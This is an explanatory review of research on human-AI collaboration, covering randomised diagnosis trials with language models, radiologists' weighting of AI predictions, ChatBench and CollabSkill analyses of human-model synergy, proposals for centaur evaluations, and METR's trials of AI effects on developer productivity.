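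Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the design of the collaboration. Their AI-alone score was about the same as in the 2024 trial, so a stronger model does not explain the improvement. But the trials were a year apart, and the later participants had more experience with chat models. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to the standard or the customised version could isolate the effect of the design.

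The order of work made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). One possible reason is that the model's opinion was less independent, and so less likely to expose the doctor's errors, when the doctor went first. Those doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to ignore these answers but apparently did not always do so. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the model's analysis in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model did.

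### Why a control group matters

ALLIANCE also shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead without a control group. Doctors using Prof. Valmed improved from 22.2% to 33.3%, but the control group improved slightly more with ordinary reference sources, from 23.3% to 35.0%. The software's clear advantage was speed, at an average of 94 seconds per case against 206.

In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the control group. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the randomised groups is the better estimate. Chance could explain the low starting point, or doctors may put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. The 75% baseline in the trial by Everett and colleagues also comes from answers given before doctors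 saw the AI's, but it is close to the 74% in the 2024 trial and so shows little sign of the same problem.

The same caution applies to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Because the gains were so large, much of the improvement probably came from the model, but the study had no control group to measure how much came from a second attempt.

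Other randomised trials of augmentation had very different results. In Pakistan, researchers at LUMS, a university, led a trial of 60 physicians who had all been trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes the design. Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. They take this as support for the idea that preparing doctors makes collaboration work. But since every participant was trained, the trial cannot show whether the training made any difference.

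Benefits on written cases may also fail to reach patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients but are not doctors, to use medical records with or without a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

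### Ignored advice or missed errors

Results may be weak because doctors ignore good advice or because they fail to catch bad advice. These lead to different mistakes, so reliance patterns can be used to tell them apart. For the disagreements between clinicians and the AI in the seven studies by Campagner and colleagues, the table shows how often clinicians rejected the AI's answer when it was right and adopted it when it was wrong. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

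| Study | AI | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers adopted | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 84% | 9% | No |
| ECG | Simulated | 59% | 14% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 63% | 15% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 66% | 15% | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 66% | 22% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 19% | 10% | Yes |
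| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 23% | 36% | Yes |

In the four studies without synergy, the main problem was that clinicians ignored the AI's advice. They kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. Human correction failed because clinicians overruled the AI too often when it was right, and they would have scored higher by deferring more. Campagner and colleagues describe these results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but their own counts fit this description poorly.

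Clinicians sometimes achieved synergy despite rejecting good advice. Those in the colitis study rejected two thirds of the AI's right answers, as did those in the study of inflammatory lesions. But the colitis clinicians were more accurate than the AI, so the AI had fewer of their errors to correct and they had more of its errors to catch. In colorectal endoscopy, bad advice was the larger problem, as the endoscopists adopted 540 wrong answers and rejected 251 right ones. Clinicians rejected far less good advice in the two studies with real AI tools, perhaps because they found those tools more convincing, but two studies are too few to tell.

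The kidney trial is another clear case of ignored advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, about a third of all answers in the AI group. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This does not mean that doctors resisted nearly all bad advice, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69, doctors would have kept at most 68 right answers by rejecting its advice, fewer than the 93 they left wrong despite good advice, so human correction would still have failed.

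In ALLIANCE, by contrast, exploratory analyses found substantial over-reliance on Prof. Valmed, while under-reliance was uncommon, MedPage Today reports. With the software, the doctors' accuracy rose from 22% to 33.3%, the same as the software's own. Their average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%, so they were even more overconfident than before.

The models' accuracy partly explains these opposite results. GPT-5 was right on 77% of the kidney cases, so doctors had much more good advice to use than bad advice to catch. Prof. Valmed was wrong on two thirds of its cases, so following it was often a mistake. In the same specialty, however, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that non-expert students chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one. Their model was probably right much more often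 on those cases than Prof. Valmed was in ALLIANCE, since the students did so well with it.

The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked alone, and three groups saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possibilities or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than in the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from a single diagnosis (5.0 points) and a list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

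Seeing a list of five diagnoses seems to have made GPT-4's errors harder for radiologists to catch. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 25% to 31% of the radiologists who saw only that diagnosis gave the same wrong answer, compared with 63% to 80% of those who saw a list whose top entry was wrong. A list of five may look complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but 30% of those who saw it gave the same wrong answer, about the same as with a single diagnosis.

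The reasoning group may have beaten the single-diagnosis group partly because it received better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy still favoured the reasoning group. However, the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

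Training in AI may not prevent bad advice from misleading physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which a model's wrong suggestions misled physicians who had received such training. Sánchez considers the finding preliminary because of limits in the trial's design.

### What radiologists do with an uncertain prediction

Counts of right and wrong answers don't show how sure each partner was. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists for probabilities instead. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. It gave the probability of each finding and had no access to the clinical history.

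Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own judgements raised the score to 0.88, so synergy was possible but could not have been large.

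Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Ignoring good advice cannot explain that harm. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right estimate than before. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model with two possible mistakes:

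final log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the information correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, much as the crowdworkers in ChatBench did with chat models. Evidence that should have quadrupled the odds of a finding multiplied them by only about 1.4.

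The other mistake was correlation neglect. Radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. The model that included this mistake fitted the data clearly better than the models without it.

An invented example shows how this can lead a radiologist to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI then gives 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats it as evidence for the finding and raises the estimate to about 50%, using the fitted values of *b* and *d*. But the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account, and if the AI saw the same shadow and gave only 30%, that may be a reason to lower the estimate.

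The data support this account, though only indirectly, since nobody observed the radiologists' reasoning. The average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict (0 for absent, 1 for present) was 0.22. Seeing the AI's prediction widened the gap by 0.042 in cases where the account predicted that radiologists would move in the wrong direction. It narrowed the gap by 0.095 where the account predicted a move in the right direction that did not go too far. A model in which radiologists merely gave the AI too little weight would predict a narrower gap in both groups.

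Radiologists can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it in particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's assessment with their own. Individual results differed from the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

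## Answering questions with a stronger and a weaker chat model

An average over a group of doctors does not explain why some people gain more from a model than others. Studying this requires observing each person both alone and with a model, and separating the person's contribution from the difficulty of the questions. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) did this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using ChatBench, the dataset of crowdworkers and chat models that Kong and colleagues also analysed.

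In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited English-speaking US adults through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The participants were not experts, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts. The two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

Each participant got questions on only one subject (mathematics, physics or moral reasoning). They answered three alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama, though they weren't told which. Some could use the chatbot at once, while others had to answer each question themselves first. Everyone earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. The website blocked copying and pasting, so people had to retype the question or put it in their own words.

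The November 2026 version of Riedl and Weidmann's paper covers 667 people, 396 questions and 11,008 answers. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%, so the average participant scored between the two models.

### Estimating two abilities for each person

Raw scores are a poor guide to ability here, because participants got different questions. Someone who gets two of three hard questions right may be more able than someone who gets three easy ones right. Riedl and Weidmann therefore use item response theory, as Gor and colleagues did for quiz players, to estimate everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together. They give each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

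alone: probability = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

with a model: probability = 1 / (1 + e^(β + γ − κ))

Here θ is the person's solo ability, and β is the question's difficulty for people working alone. Collaborative ability, κ, is how well the person performs with a model, and γ is how much the question's difficulty changes when a model is available. The person's boost is κ − θ.

The same boost in ability can produce very different gains in accuracy. For example, a hypothetical person with a solo ability of 0, working alone, has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. If the person's collaborative ability is 1.5 and the question is no easier or harder with a model (γ = 0), the chance with a model is 62%, a gain of 35 points. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, the same boost raises the chance from 88% to 97%, a gain of only 9 points.

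Each person gave only three solo answers. The statistical method compensates by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, but the typical uncertainty in one person's solo ability (0.91) was still larger than the spread of ability across people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the data can describe the population but cannot reliably rank individuals.

### Who gained most

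Working with Llama raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24, after adjusting for ability and difficulty, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they compare the pair only with the person working alone, so the gains are what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation.

Solo and collaborative ability had a correlation of 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), and a statistical model with both abilities predicted unseen answers better than a model with only one. This suggests that working well with a chatbot is partly a separate skill. But the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79) among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Solo ability would explain about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability at the lower correlation and about 41% at the higher one. Six questions measure solo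 ability better than three, so the two abilities are probably more closely related than the lower correlation suggests.

The least able participants gained the most, and gains were largest on the hardest questions. The variance in ability was nearly 60% lower with a model than without one (about 35% lower in standard deviation). This is partly a ceiling effect, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve. No participant had a clearly negative expected boost, though a real loss would be hard to detect from a dozen answers.

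Riedl and Weidmann also looked for signs that people were working out what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. Earlier research had linked this kind of reasoning, which psychologists call theory of mind, to good teamwork between people. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each participant's messages from 0 to 5. It gave credit for supplying missing context, asking for reasons and challenging mistakes, but also for greetings and thanks.

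People with higher scores did better with a chatbot, and the scores correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability could not predict. Participants also got better replies on questions where their messages scored higher than usual, which a fixed trait such as general experience with chatbots would not explain. The scores had no clear link with how well people performed alone, but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule one out.

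This evidence does not show that perspective-taking causes better collaboration. A clear and complete question may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what information the chatbot had. GPT-4.1 also scored both the messages and the replies, so some of the link between them could reflect biases in its scoring. Human raters agreed poorly with each other about the messages, although their average scores were consistent and agreed moderately well with GPT-4.1's.

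### Did people just copy the answers?

People improved with a chatbot's help even on questions that it could not reliably answer alone, which suggests that they did more than copy its answers. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable for a model if the model alone got it right in no more than half of its attempts. People's log-odds of answering correctly rose by 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01) on unsolvable questions and by 1.40 on solvable ones. For someone with a 50% chance alone, that means a rise to 69% on unsolvable questions and to 80% on solvable ones. People who gained more on one type of question also tended to gain more on the other.

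Another test used the participants who had answered each question themselves first. In 1,395 cases, either the person or the model was right, but not both. Someone who switched to the model's answer 60% of the time, regardless of who was right, would adopt 60% of the model's right answers and keep 40% of their own right answers, and these two percentages add up to 100%. The participants' percentages added up to 147%, so they had some ability to tell when to switch.

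Riedl and Weidmann then compared these conversations with one-way advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had asked crowdworkers to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI displayed an answer, its confidence and, in most conditions, an explanation. It was not a chat model, and participants could not reply to it. Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the AI and people answered with similar accuracy, so this is one of the few large experiments designed around comparable skill.

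| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy (points) | Gain where AI was right | Loss where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +3.5 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +4.9 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +4.3 | 24.7 | 14.2 |

The pairs scored higher than either partner alone on all three tasks, but only because of the questions the AI got right. It got 23 questions wrong, and on every one, people did worse with its advice than without it. Explanations did not help overall, since they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The LSAT result may also depend on the particular questions used. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for synergy was −2.1 to 9.9 points.

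People therefore lost accuracy when one-way advice was wrong, but gained accuracy on questions that the chat models could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that people do more than copy a model's answers when they converse with it.

### What the models could do alone

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the advice in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues was certainly wrong on the relevant questions, whereas "unsolvable" in ChatBench means that the model failed a much harder version of the test. The models got their solo scores of 71% and 39% on a test where they had to reply with a single letter and could not show any working, but in a conversation they could reason through the problem.

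Chang and colleagues also tested the models without restricting the form of the answer. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to answer with a single letter and 85% when it could answer in free text. GPT-4o could therefore answer many of the supposedly unsolvable questions in a chat, and people could have copied its answers. The same problem affects the count of disagreements, because the chatbot may have given the right answer in conversations where the researchers coded it as wrong.

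The table gives averages across subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each. The scores for people alone are slightly above the 55.5% that Riedl and Weidmann report.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| Model alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Together, chatbot available at once | 78% | 69% |
| Together, own answer first | 78% | 73% |

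With single-letter scores, people working with GPT-4o did better than either partner alone. With free-text scores, synergy was about −9 points, so people would have done better to accept all of GPT-4o's answers. Llama looked much weaker than the participants but was actually comparable in skill, and people working with it did better than either partner alone by 5 to 9 points.

Even that gain mostly disappears within each subject area. People scored much higher than Llama on moral reasoning (79% against 49%) but lower on physics (46% against 62%). Using people's answers for moral reasoning and Llama's for everything else would have scored 70%, about the same as the pairs.

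Within a single subject, people and models were most closely matched in skill on moral reasoning, where people scored 73% and GPT-4o 72%, and on college mathematics, where people scored 40% and Llama 41%. In both cases, the pairs scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher than either partner alone. These gains are in the direction theory predicts for partners of nearly equal skill, but are too small to be statistically significant in samples of this size.

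In one analysis, Riedl and Weidmann used free-text scores to look at questions by difficulty. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever partner was more accurate on that question. This is better evidence that conversation helps than the result on "unsolvable" questions, but the effect is much smaller than the headline gains. In the same analysis, collaborative ability mattered more on questions that the model tended to get right, so much of the skill may be getting a good answer out of the model and recognising it.

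The conversations support that reading. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost never got right alone but that a person and the model answered correctly together. In nearly half of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer, so the person's wording or follow-up questions may have helped. In the rest, the person found the right answer without the chatbot giving it, perhaps sometimes by guessing.

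Pairs sometimes gave wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often because the person had left out information or asked something slightly different. Clinicians in several of the medical studies rejected good advice, but these participants often never received it. The ban on copying and pasting probably made this more common than in ordinary use.

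Everyone worked alone before working with a chatbot, so practice could explain part of the gain. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with participants who did a second round alone before they got the chatbot. These participants did slightly worse in the second round, which suggests fatigue, so the order of the tasks probably made the chatbot's benefit look smaller.

The objection that all the questions were multiple choice is harder to answer. The formulas don't account for guessing, which gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. People giving a single short answer also cannot divide the work, check a draft or improve it over several hours, and an expert's knowledge might matter most in those tasks.

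### Rating people and agents from their joint work

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks with more experienced people. They recruited 93 US workers through the freelancing website Upwork. The workers averaged 9.6 years of experience in their occupations and received tasks from their own fields, such as law, consulting and finance. Each task required a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, report or set of slides.

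The study covered 386 sessions on 165 tasks. For each task, a worker used one of five AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and carry out several steps on their own. Two of the agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, also graded every result from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two scores to limit bias towards an agent's own work. In a check on 135 pieces of work, the automatic scores correlated at 0.72 with official ones.

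A high score could be due to a good agent or a good worker. CollabSkill separates them with a method like those that online games use to rate players in teams. It assumes that

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + random error

and updates its estimates after each session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current estimates are 70 for the agent and 5 for the worker, and the pair scores 85 instead of the expected 75. The method divides the surprise of 10 points according to how uncertain each estimate is. If the variance is 1 for the agent's skill, 4 for the worker's skill and 5 for random error, the agent's estimate rises by 1 point and the worker's by 4, and the remaining 5 points count as luck. Since most workers used several agents, the method can compare agents that worked with the same person.

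The final rating is the estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so an agent cannot rank highly on a few lucky sessions.

| Agent | Rating with workers | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | not reported |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | not reported |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

Shao and colleagues also tested three of the agents alone, and these ranked in the opposite order from their ranking with workers. The solo scores were close, however, and the ranking with workers is less certain than the ranking method implies. The method gives a probability above 99.9% that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled the sessions, Cowork came first in only 71% of the samples. Both agents used the same language model, so any real difference between them is probably due to their different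 interfaces.

Differences between workers were larger. Shao and colleagues compared each session with the same agent working alone from instructions written by an AI researcher. The top quarter of workers beat the agent in 74% of comparisons and the bottom quarter in 27%. This contrast is partly circular, because the researchers sorted the workers using scores from the same sessions. A fairer test would rate workers on some tasks and compare them with the agent on others.

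Workers who were more familiar with language models tended to have higher skill estimates (correlation 0.30). The number of messages they sent made almost no difference to the score, but sessions scored somewhat higher when workers showed more of the behaviors that Anthropic associates with skilled AI use.

CollabSkill's estimate of a worker's skill combines professional knowledge with skill at using AI, because no one did the tasks without an agent. It therefore differs from Riedl and Weidmann's collaborative ability. An accountant, for example, could rate highly because of their accounting knowledge. Without workers' solo scores, the study also cannot show whether the workers and agents had comparable skill, or whether working together produced synergy.

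### Making the pair the unit of benchmarking

Most benchmarks still test models alone. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should use "centaur evaluations" more, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They reason that benchmarks influence what developers build, so competing on how well a model does human work alone will lead developers to make models that replace people, while competing on how well people do with a model will lead them to make better partners. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. The argument is plausible, but ChatBench and CollabSkill do not test whether different benchmarks would change what developers build.

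The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out what such an evaluation must specify: who the people are, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It treats performance as a function of two resources:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

The pair's performance, *Y*, is a function of the computing budget, *K*, and the minutes of human time, *L*. Setting *K* to zero gives the human's solo baseline, and setting *L* to zero gives the model's. The function also shows how much extra human time improves performance. Suppose a lawyer working alone for an hour scores 60 and a model alone scores 70. Together they score 78 if the lawyer spends ten minutes and 80 if the lawyer spends an hour. Synergy is positive in both cases, but the last 50 minutes add only 2 points.

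Cost is the main obstacle to these studies. ChatBench's main study paid 650 people at least $3,250 in total to test two models, and CollabSkill paid about $7,700 for 386 sessions. Specialists such as radiologists would cost far more. The results also depend on who takes part, which makes them harder to reproduce, and developers may have replaced the models by the time a study ends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

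Researchers can adapt existing benchmarks, as Chang and colleagues did, or write tasks specifically for pairs. *CentaurEval*, a programming benchmark, takes the second approach with problems meant to require both partners. Models alone solved 0.67% of them and people alone 18.89%. Researchers can use such problems to compare models as partners, but not to estimate how often collaboration helps in ordinary work, because the designers chose the problems to require collaboration.

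A cheaper option is to have a language model play the human. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real ChatBench conversations and had it play the user on 159 new questions. Before training, it made too few mistakes and greatly overestimated how well pairs would do. After training, the question-by-question correlation between its accuracy and that of real pairs rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But Llama's free-text score alone predicted the accuracy of its pairs almost as well, with a correlation of 0.61. The simulator had learned from people in the same study, so it might do worse with experts or different tasks.

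Simulation is more useful for comparing ways of organising a team, because researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), one language model played every member of teams that analysed archaeological data. The model scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, but 0.63 in a team with two simulated human specialists. When the team first agreed who was responsible for what and who had to approve which steps, the score rose by 0.13.

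That result could help researchers decide which arrangements to try with real people. It cannot show what real archaeologists would contribute, because the simulated specialists had the same underlying knowledge as their AI partner and differed only in their instructions. Shao and colleagues add that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too alike, and don't show frustration as real users do. These are serious limits for studying how people differ in their ability to collaborate.

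## Experienced programmers randomised to work with or without AI

Two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed expert programmers through hours of their own work and measured how long their tasks took with and without AI.

### The trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took two hours on average. The developers earned $150 an hour.

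For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models. The developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

Some of these tasks took minutes and others hours, so one group could easily end up with longer tasks by chance. To correct for this, the developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. They did so before the coin flip, so its outcome could not influence the forecasts. The forecasts were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The researchers used them in a regression of roughly this form:

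log(actual time) = *a* + *b* × log(forecast time without AI) + *c* × AI

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the data, and the estimated change in time is e^*c* − 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers expect the AI-allowed tasks to take 110 minutes without AI and the other tasks 100 minutes. The AI-allowed tasks actually take 132 minutes and the others 100. The raw difference is 32%, but developers expected the AI-allowed tasks to take 10% longer even without AI. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, AI increased the time by 20% (132 / 110 = 1.2).

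In the trial, tasks where AI was allowed took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder. After adjustment for difficulty, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The trial was too small to test these explanations individually.

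The trial was also too small to show much about other programmers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that, if results varied as much between repeat trials as they do between medical and economic trials, a repeat might find that people using AI take anything from 55% less time to 193% more. It puts the probability that AI slows people down on average at 66% to 79%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who were unusually able to work without them. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

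### Believing that AI saves time

The gap between what people believed and what the researchers measured may matter for longer than the slowdown itself. Thirty-four outside experts in economics and 54 in machine learning made forecasts after reading a detailed description of the trial.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
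| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Afterwards, the developers believed that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken about 80 minutes with it, but it had actually taken about 119. They could tell which tasks would take longer, so they were not poor judges of time in general. But no one did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw the difference they were trying to estimate. Some also found work with AI less tiring, which may have felt like working faster. Users' ratings of how helpful a model is may therefore be a poor guide to how much time it saves.

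People's estimates have risen since then. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

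Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in half an hour instead of eight. The work went 16 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent eight hours on something so minor, so the gain in value is much smaller.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. They could inspect published work for two of the seven and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

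### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many programmers had started using AI agents. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust the data. The table shows the results METR (2026) published.

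| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both newer results are also consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but that the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much more.

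The most serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Those who refused to take part were probably the ones who expected the most help from AI. The trial could therefore measure AI's effect only on people still willing to work without it.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

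An invented example shows how this biases the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Tasks | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that AI helps with a little | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Four that AI helps with a lot | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All ten, on average | 100 | 70 | 30% |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial will measure a saving of about 30%. But the developer does not want to risk having to do the last four by hand, and submits only the other six. Those six are correctly randomised, but the trial measures a saving of 10%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would reduce the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 30%. Adjusting for forecast length would not help either, because all ten tasks take equally long without AI.

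Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. If developers abandon the tasks that go worst without AI, the completed tasks make working without it look easier than it is.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. At the lower rate, fewer people may have been willing to give up a tool they liked. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed between the trials, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

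Agents also made it harder to measure how long each task took. Suppose an agent works on one task for 40 minutes while the developer does another. If the developer counts those 40 minutes towards both tasks, AI looks slower than it is. If the developer counts only the few minutes spent instructing the agent and checking its work, the result depends on how well the developer remembers them. METR considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

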